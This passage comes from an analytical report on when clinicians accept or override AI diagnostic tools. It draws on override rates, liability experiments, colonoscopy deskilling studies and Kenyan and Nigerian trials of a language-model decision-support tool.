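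Some of the disagreements may not be overrides, because the tool and the clinician assess different things. The tool estimates whether an artery is at least 70% narrowed, while the clinician judges whether stress disturbs the heart's movement. A patient with a 60% narrowing could have both a positive stress test and a correct low-risk rating from the tool. The published counts also don't show whether clinicians changed their interpretation after seeing the report, or whether the clinician or the tool was right.

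### Comparing the rates

The next table compares the shares of flags and all-clears that clinicians rejected. The second column counts every flag, while the third counts only flags for problems that clinicians had not already acted on.

| Setting and decision | All flags rejected | New flags rejected | All-clears overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung clots, signed report | 16% | Unknown | 1.8% |
| Stress echocardiography, interpretation | 49% | Unknown | 14% |
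| German screening, radiologist's reading | About 29% | 52% | 5.2% |
| German screening, recall | Unknown | 76% | 1.2% |
| Swedish screening, recall | 76% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Aberdeen screening, recall | About 81% | 96% | Not shown to readers |

The order of reading explains part of the difference. In Germany and Aberdeen, clinicians saw a flag only after deciding that the mammogram was normal, so every flag contradicted their decision. The lung-clot figures, by contrast, include all the obvious clots that any radiologist would have found. In the Swedish trial, including flags that a radiologist had also raised lowered the panel's rejection rate from 95% to 76%.

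Prevalence and the tool's threshold matter at least as much. The lung-clot tool flagged about 11% of scans, and radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10%, so most of the flags could be right. In Aberdeen, the tool flagged nearly 15% of women, but only about 1% had a known cancer. Even if it had flagged every woman with a known cancer, about 93% of its flags would have been false.

The German safety net used a much stricter threshold and covered only 1.5% of examinations. Nine of every 100 alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one of every 100 new flags in Sweden and Aberdeen, so German radiologists had better reason to accept an alert. Accepting one also had smaller consequences, because it sent the mammogram to a discussion, while in Aberdeen it meant recalling the woman.

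Override rates also depend on whether the tool reports disease or gives an all-clear. Clinicians override few all-clears because few are wrong, and because they have to find something the tool did not mark. The exception is stress echocardiography, where the patients already had suspected disease and the tool was looking for severe narrowing. A low override rate for all-clears can occur whether clinicians check carefully or not at all, and the difference matters most when the tool misses disease.

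Workload is the hardest influence to isolate because the records don't show how busy each radiologist was when the tool flagged a scan. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of lung-clot flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference that could be due to chance. The average number of lung-clot scans per radiologist per month almost doubled after the tool arrived, from 5.3 to 10.4, and busier radiologists might have checked flags less carefully.

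These rates can't be used to estimate how often doctors override sepsis alerts. The same patient can set off several warnings, and a doctor who dismisses one may already have started antibiotics, so counting every dismissal as an override could include cases of good care. Logs from Kenyan clinics address part of this problem by recording whether a language model's warning was still in place at the end of the visit.

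## Why clinicians accept or reject the output

Hospital records show which outputs clinicians reject but seldom why. Clinicians can give their reasons in surveys and interviews, but they may describe what they think they should do rather than what they actually do, and they can't report influences they don't notice.

A study at US veterans' hospitals shows how easily doctors can miss a tool's influence on their work. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, partly for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. At 42 hospitals that received a tool for marking possible growths on the screen, the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. At 97 hospitals without the tool, it fell slightly. Yet 40% of the surveyed doctors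 who had the tool thought it had made no difference to their detection rate. Some were probably right, but the average increase suggests that others' rates had changed without their realizing it.

Half of the doctors complained of too many false alarms, but 77% supported using the tool. Doctors who make this complaint may therefore still use a tool and benefit from it.

Surveys are even less informative about how well clinicians use a veto. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a survey by the company Sermo in which 99% of physicians wanted final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Clinician B from the invented example in the first section, who caught only 10% of the tool's errors, could have given the same answer.

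### How cardiologists handle a conflicting result

Besides analyzing the stress echocardiography trial, Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed 61 British consultant cardiologists about AI tools in general. The cardiologists considered two situations, one in which they had diagnosed coronary artery disease and the AI disagreed, and one in which they had found no disease but the AI reported some.

In both situations, their most common response was to order more tests. Others would ask a colleague or recheck the patient's records, and a few would do nothing further. This suggests that clinicians who disagree with a tool often delay deciding whether to accept its output. More tests may settle the matter, but they cost money and can worry or harm patients. Mahdavi and colleagues calculate that if false positives rose by one percentage point across Britain's 61,000 stress echocardiograms a year, about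 610 patients would have unnecessary investigations, costing roughly £1.4 million.

On average, the cardiologists also said they would disregard the AI and do nothing further if they were at least 69% sure of a diagnosis of disease, or 65% sure of a diagnosis of no disease. Those thresholds are low if the tool is reasonably accurate. Suppose a cardiologist is 69% sure that a patient has the disease, and the tool gives a low-risk result that is four times as likely in patients without it. If the tool's evidence is independent of the cardiologist's, the chance of disease falls to about 36%. A cardiologist following the stated rule would still keep the original diagnosis, which is an example of automation neglect.

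When cardiologists had diagnosed disease, those with more confidence in AI set a higher threshold for disregarding the AI. The threshold was about 8 percentage points higher for each step up a five-point scale of confidence. When they had not diagnosed disease, the link was weaker and could be due to chance.

Mahdavi and colleagues take the answers as a sign that cardiologists seek confirmation rather than simply defer to AI. But the survey can't rule out automation bias, because its questions covered only conflicts the cardiologist had noticed. The trial can't settle the question either, because its published counts don't show whether clinicians first ordered another test or asked a colleague.

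### False alarms and mistaken theories about the tool

Clinicians who work with sepsis alerts give more specific reasons for ignoring them. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, lists frequent false alarms, alert fatigue and algorithms that staff can't understand. Nurses and doctors also thought they could notice things at the bedside that the software could not. They valued predictions more when a patient's data were hard to interpret, or when the alert came with a specific action to take.

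*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* describes a similar preference among five clinicians who discussed a sepsis case. They were skeptical of AI advice on simple steps, such as the first fluids and antibiotics, but more open to it on harder ones, such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to show how common this preference is. If it is common, clinicians may reject advice on easy decisions, where the tool is usually right, and accept it on hard ones, where they are less able to spot an error. They would then override the wrong advice, even if their override rate looked reasonable.

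Mistaken ideas about how a tool works could have the same effect. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes an earlier study in which a researcher, Elish, observed staff using a sepsis alert system that did not explain its warnings. One nurse wrongly believed that it searched the medical record for keywords, and so might dismiss a correct alert after assuming that the word "infection" in an old note had triggered it. One doctor told coworkers to trust the system because it was probably smarter than clinicians, which could lead them to accept its errors.

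### Nurses who have to follow an alert

Sometimes the person who spots a tool's error has no authority to reject its output. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes a case involving Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, but Beebe was sure that it was wrong and had not accounted for the patient's leukemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for any flagged patient, and Beebe could override the alert only with the approval of a physician, who was not at the bedside.

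In a more dangerous case described in Scientific American, a charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, responded to a sepsis alert by telling emergency nurse Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys might not remove the fluid, which could then build up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused.

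The alert may well have been right, since the usual treatment can harm a patient who does have sepsis. Hart rejected the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert. A log that recorded only whether staff agreed with the diagnosis would not show this kind of override.

These two accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is. American Nurse cites a survey of 2,300 nurses by the largest American nurses' union, which has an interest in protecting its members' authority. Among the nurses in that survey who worked where AI heavily directed care, 69% said the algorithm routinely contradicted what they knew to be right, and most could not override it.

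Hierarchy can also make it harder to act on an alert. In Elish's study, nurses had to phone doctors about flagged patients. They gathered more information beforehand "to arm ourselves for that phone call", as one put it. A busy nurse might not act on a correct alert because persuading the doctor would take too much work.

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, divides them into 27% who tended to trust AI too much, 41% with balanced trust and 32% who resisted it. The resistant group had the strongest intention to override alerts and the lowest psychological safety, meaning confidence that they could speak up without being punished. This suggests that nurses who are afraid to speak up do not override less, although they might be expected to. Alert fatigue had the strongest link with the intention to override.

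Perhaps nurses who can't question an alert openly plan to ignore it quietly. But the nurses answered all the questions at one point in time and reported only what they intended to do, so the survey can't establish cause or show how they would act. A strict protocol probably leads to too few overrides when someone checks compliance, and may lead to unrecorded overrides when nobody checks.

### Blame for rejecting a correct finding

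A patient can sue a clinician for rejecting an AI tool's advice that proves right or for following advice that proves wrong. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for an AI tool's errors, and another 41% favored sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

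Bernstein and colleagues tested which of the two mistakes jurors blame more. In their experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), 1,334 American adults acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the bleed, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong. AZmed, which sells radiology AI, reports some of the exact percentages.

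| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that half of its flags were false | 49% |

In every version, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm. Jurors were much harsher when the radiologist had rejected a correct flag than when the radiologist had agreed with a wrong all-clear. A second case, about a missed lung cancer, showed a similar pattern, at 79% and 64%. In the brain case, the figures were 50% when the radiologist agreed with the AI and 56% when the radiologist worked without one. That difference could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that agreeing with an AI protects a radiologist better than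 not using one.

The last row suggests that a hospital could reduce the pressure to accept flags by measuring and disclosing its tool's error rates. But half of this imaginary tool's flags were false, and jurors might have less sympathy for a radiologist who rejected a flag from a tool that was nearly always right.

### What a second reading changes

The order of reading also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors and the same brain case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, and the radiologist wrongly rejected the flag. In one version, the radiologist read the images only once, after the AI had flagged them, and in the other, the radiologist read them both before and after seeing the AI's result.

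AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% of jurors sided against a radiologist who did a single reading, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist did two. The 52.9% is close to the 56% who sided against the radiologist in the earlier experiment when no AI was used. An independent first reading could therefore protect radiologists who reject an AI flag, which might make them more willing to reject one.

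That protection doesn't show that the second reading is better for patients. In this experiment, the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer, and that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

### How doctors judge other doctors

American malpractice trials often have lay juries, whereas German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared the people who might judge such cases in the two countries. It repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and added German participants.

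In the scenario, an AI recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the resulting dose harms the patient. Each participant read one version and rated how reasonable the physician's decision was, from 1 to 7.

| AI's advice and physician's decision | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
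| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

All three groups judged a physician more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice to give the standard dose than for accepting it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, they gave similar ratings to physicians who accepted the advice and those who rejected it.

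In both the second and third rows, the patient receives a nonstandard dose. American adults and German physicians rated that choice as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. A physician who departs from standard care may therefore face less blame, and have some legal protection, if an AI recommended doing so. The experiment concerned treatment, though, and people might judge a wrong diagnosis differently.

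### How far mock juries predict real verdicts

These experiments are better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size. Participants read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear competing experts, see the images and deliberate together, and may also hear lawyers for both sides argue about whether the AI was reliable. The German physicians were volunteers from four university hospitals, so they may differ from court-appointed experts.

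Most malpractice cases never reach a jury. According to Penn State, the researchers used hypothetical cases because real ones usually settle out of the public record, and those that go to trial can take years. The experiments may still affect settlements if lawyers and insurers use them to guess what a jury would do.

Fear of blame can change clinicians' behavior even if they misjudge the legal risk. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo extra tests and suffer anxiety as a result. Accepting a false flag may lead to an unnecessary scan, but a radiologist who rejects a true one may be sued over a missed bleed. If the software keeps the rejected mark in the image archive, the plaintiff can use it as evidence.

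Liability can therefore help explain why clinicians override too few flags, including false ones. It can't explain why breast-screening reviewers in Aberdeen dismissed 96% of new flags, though those reviewers worked under a different legal system. It also gives radiologists little reason to accept an AI's all-clear when they suspect disease, because reporting a suspicious area protects them from blame for a miss. If they overlook disease after an all-clear, automation bias is a more likely cause than liability.

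### Detection without AI in Polish colonoscopy

Clinicians may also accept wrong outputs because they have lost some of the skill they need to recognize them. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about this. The best-known evidence of this loss of skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish clinics before and after they introduced a polyp-detection tool.

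The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the tool arrived in late 2021, it was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could see how the same doctors performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the tool arrived, leaving out each clinic's first 100 procedures after its arrival.

Before the doctors had the tool, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

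The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully.

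Results from days when doctors used the tool add to the doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, down from 28.4% before they had the tool. This smaller drop could be chance, but earlier trials had found that such tools raise detection by about 8 percentage points, so the rate should have risen. Either the doctors' own searching had worsened even with the tool on, or the patients had changed.

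The harm to patients is also unclear. In colonoscopies without AI, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 procedures. The doctors found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after.

### Later studies of colonoscopy skill

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

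| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. But the experienced doctors' result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If both results are right, AI may have reduced the Polish doctors' effort on days without it, and this effect may disappear once doctors stop using the tool altogether. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Lenharo that more research was needed to confirm the loss of skill.

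A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), was closer to the Polish arrangement. It covers a center that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years. Among 2,356 patients examined without AI, the detection rate did not decline. The doctors may have gained enough ordinary experience in that period to hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the Japanese study found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. It attributes this to the tool drawing attention to trivial growths. That would be a serious fault, but invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps, so the patients in the rooms with and without AI may also have differed.

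These studies don't establish a lasting loss of skill among trained doctors. They provide less evidence about doctors who learn with AI from the beginning, because even the less experienced Norwegians had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies. An editorial that Calafiore cites warns that trainees could come to depend on AI, which would hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it.

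### Why lost skill would weaken a veto

To correct a tool's miss, a clinician has to find what the tool did not mark, which takes much the same skill as working alone. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. In the earlier example of a tool with 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, clinicians had to correct more than 45 to make up for their mistaken overrides. If they corrected 50, the veto would prevent a net 5 errors. If their ability to correct errors then fell by the same proportion as the Polish detection rate, they would correct only about 39, and the veto would add a net 6 errors.

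This calculation is optimistic, because clinicians who lose skill might override too few of the tool's misses and also reject more of its correct outputs. A hospital might not notice the loss of skill while the tool was working well, since most final decisions would still be right. The hospital would also find it harder to switch off a faulty tool if its staff could no longer work safely without it.

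Hospital leaders disagree about how much it matters if clinicians lose skills. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health, who wants hospitals to decide which skills clinicians need to retain. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalls worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery.

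Chehade's comparison supports letting clinicians lose skills that a tool has made unnecessary. But a hospital that relies on clinicians to catch a tool's diagnostic errors still needs clinicians who can make the diagnosis themselves.

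## Trials in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

In Kenyan and Nigerian primary care, the person deciding whether to override an AI tool is often not a doctor. Kenya's clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask. They could gain a lot from a tool that checks their work, but may find its errors harder to recognize than a specialist would. Most of the Kenyan evidence comes from Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which has used two versions of a language-model tool called AI Consult.

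### Advice on request

Penda introduced version 1 in February 2024. A clinical officer who wanted advice clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose one of four kinds of feedback, such as a short summary or a longer "comprehensive consult". The software sent the visit's data, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model, and the reply appeared in a text box.

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. They also interviewed clinicians and other staff about when they used it. Some clinicians didn't ask for advice if a case looked familiar, so the tool couldn't catch mistakes in cases they wrongly thought were simple. Those who did ask weighed the reply against their own knowledge. They complained that the tool recommended drugs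 unavailable in Kenya and tests their clinics rarely did, and that it once mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic, all of which are good reasons to override it.

Clinicians gave a thumbs up or down to 31% of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But they often didn't act on the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had used the tool. The clinicians made no changes in response to the advice in 62% of these visits, minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%.

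The review covered only the comprehensive consult, which clinicians used on its own in 9 to 13% of the visits with AI advice in those months. They usually preferred the summary, and may have acted on its shorter advice more often.

### Harmful advice in the final notes

The reviewers judged that 115 of the 1,469 replies (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. From the final notes, clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly. They rejected the other 48 (42%). Penda's quality team checked the patients' later records and found that none had been harmed as a result.

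A local clinician could easily catch some of the tool's errors. In one case, it read the abbreviation "FGC" as female genital circumcision, when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters.

The tool also helped clinicians correct their own mistakes. The reviewers found a safety concern in 547 of the clinicians' initial notes, and judged that the advice led clinicians to reduce a risk in 118 visits. In the abstract, Agweyu and colleagues describe all 118 risks as fully mitigated and put them at 12.1% of the amended records. The full text shows that this percentage belongs to only 67 of them, out of 552 amended records. Clinicians reduced the risk only partly in the other 51. All 118 together make up 21.4% of the amended records. (It is a coincidence that 67 is also the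 number of harmful recommendations that reached the final notes.)

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Much of this gap could arise from clinicians leaving their notes unchanged, without any preference for bad advice. The researchers audited the 37 recommendations rated as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Such a treatment stays in the final notes if the clinician does nothing, whereas a helpful correction appears only if the clinician changes something.

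The number of replies judged harmful also depends on the reviewer. Penda's team had earlier scored 99 of the tool's replies and rated none as unsafe. At a harm rate of 7.8%, about eight would have been unsafe. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so the two groups probably applied different standards or saw different kinds of replies. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

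### Advice that appears by itself

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how version 2 works. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on, the model checks the record and returns a color:

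- green means no concerns, and a checkmark appears;
- yellow means moderate concerns, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore;
- red means a safety-critical problem, and a message appears that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Small changes in timing affected how easily clinicians could accept the advice. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable changing it. Early prompts also produced too many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

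Yellow advice can also affect a patient's care. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. She then received a yellow message with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

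### The left-in-red rate

Penda used the left-in-red rate to measure whether clinicians acted on the most serious alerts. This is the share of visits in which the tool's last output was still red for at least one part of the record. For example, a clinician might get a red alert for prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic. If the clinician removes the drug, the model checks the record again and probably returns yellow or green. If the clinician keeps it, the visit counts as left in red.

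From January to April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits handled by 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it.

At first, the left-in-red rate was 35 to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts and found that most were sound. They then arranged for respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, praised clinicians who used the tool well, and told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers. Many were surprised by their ranking. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the shadow-mode group.

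The comparison with shadow mode makes it unlikely that a change in the patients caused the fall. It doesn't isolate the effect of coaching, though, because in the first month Penda also fixed slow replies and red alerts that had not always been visible.

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of visits in which the first output for at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, but stayed at 45 to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. Clinicians may have learned to give better care, to write fuller notes, or both.

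### Whether the colors matched real errors

Korom and colleagues asked physicians who knew nothing about the tool to rate a sample of the visits from the written record. The next table shows how often these physicians found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the last color the tool showed. For clinicians without the tool, the table uses the color they would have seen.

| Part of the visit | Last output red | Last output yellow | Last output green |
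|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For three of the four parts, errors were more common when the visit ended in red. For tests, the color made no clear difference, so the table provides no evidence that clearing a red alert about tests improves care. However, the left-in-red rate counts alerts about tests and treatment equally.

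The reviewers found no meaningful diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis, but found one in about a fifth of those left in green.

### The left-in-red rate as a target

The case for using the rate as a target is that clinicians were ignoring a lot of good advice. Before the coaching, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool than without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. During the coaching, they were 12.7% lower with the tool, and diagnostic errors were 16.0% lower.

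Two deaths also show the possible consequences of a missed alert. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool. Running in shadow mode, it had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with a low oxygen level whose clinician did have the tool. It recommended oxygen, but this was during the first month, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician saw the alerts. Tracking the left-in-red rate would at least give a clinic a reason to find out why such alerts had gone unheeded.

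The case against the target is that it penalizes a justified veto as much as a careless one. Suppose 100 visits each produce a red alert, and five of the alerts are wrong. A clinician who rejects only the five wrong alerts leaves five visits in red. A clinician who follows every alert leaves none, and so ranks higher despite making five plans worse. A third clinician, who rejects five correct alerts and follows the rest, including the five wrong ones, gets the same score as the first.

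Clinicians at Penda described alerts they thought were wrong. One complained of getting a red alert for prescribing an injection even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. To protect a ranking, that clinician might switch to tablets or add words to the notes until the alert went away.

That second response is an example of Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. The tool's ratings depend only on what clinicians write, so they can improve their ratings by writing more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Korom and colleagues raise the same concern about using language models to rate the notes. In GPT-4.1's ratings, the tool reduced treatment errors by 21.5%, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The difference may be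 because clinicians had learned to write notes that language models rate highly.

Penda could reduce this problem by reviewing a sample of the visits left in red and removing justified vetoes from the clinician's score. It would also need to check some visits where an alert disappeared, to see whether the clinician had changed the care or only the notes.

### Fewer errors on paper, little change for patients

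UCSF's *Editor's Pick* suggests that unusually high baseline error rates and a nonstandard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported improvement. Judging from the published effects, reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and diagnostic errors in about 35%. The reviewers often disagreed about which visits contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

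When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

Whether patients later seek care elsewhere is a poor guide to whether their original care was correct. Those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Some patients probably wanted an unnecessary drug and went elsewhere if they didn't get it.

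The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). Most of the extra time came in visits where the model ran many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent that time responding to the advice.

### The randomized trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether version 2 of the tool improved patients' health. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

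Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference was not statistically significant.

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were lower. This may be because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group. If treatment failure was already more likely at clinics that supplied a larger share of the AI group, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. But the result is weak evidence of a benefit because its direction depends on the adjustment.

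The trial gives stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They calculate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan in the written records appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But clinicians prescribed antibiotics to about the same share of patients with a fever with the tool (76%) as without it (79%).

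Two features of the trial may have reduced the tool's apparent effect. Penda added no incentives for clinicians to follow the advice, although the largest improvement in the earlier study came after coaching. The trial also began four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just been using the tool and may have kept what they learned from it. Penda's clinics are urban and well equipped, so the results may not carry over to rural sites.

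### A thousand red alerts

The trial also provides the most detailed evidence on how clinical officers used their veto. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. For each alert, they judged whether the advice was safe and appropriate, how far the clinician had followed it, and whether the clinician's decision was justified. The table combines the panel's grades into three levels of safety.

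| Clinician's response | Safe advice | Neutral advice | Unsafe advice | All alerts | Decision judged justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 6 | 9 | 195 | 180 |
| Followed partly | 532 | 25 | 16 | 573 | 86 |
| Not followed | 206 | 9 | 17 | 232 | 18 |
| Total | 918 | 40 | 42 | 1,000 | 284 |

Clinicians rejected outright 17 of the 42 unsafe recommendations (40%, close to the 42% with version 1) and 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%). They were therefore better than chance at recognizing unsafe advice. But because most of the advice was safe, they rejected about 12 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. By this count, these rejections were worthwhile only if following unsafe advice does more than 12 times as much harm as ignoring safe advice.

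Most responses were partial, meaning that clinicians took only some of the steps an alert suggested. The panel judged 487 of these 573 partial responses unjustified, which was most of the 716 unjustified decisions. A log that recorded only "accepted" or "rejected" would not show which responses were partial.

Agweyu and colleagues' counts also help to set a sensible goal for the left-in-red rate. If 40% of visits produced a red alert and about 4% of those alerts were unsafe, a perfect clinician would leave fewer than 2% of visits in red to avoid following unsafe advice. When 20 or 40% of visits are left in red, most of them probably involve safe advice that the clinician didn't fully follow. But zero is too low a target. About a tenth of the clinicians had reached zero by the end of the 2025 study, and they may have been accepting some advice they should have rejected.

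However, the panel judged the decisions only from records, so some of the 206 rejections of safe advice may have had good reasons that the panel couldn't see. For example, a clinical officer might reject a recommended test because the patient can't afford it, but not write this down.

### Two care plans for each Nigerian patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that can test how much such missing information matters. The study included 660 patients and 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma and are trained mainly in prevention, basic treatment and referral.

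At each visit, a health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. Next, a physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated the health worker's plans from before and after the model's comments, without being told which was which.

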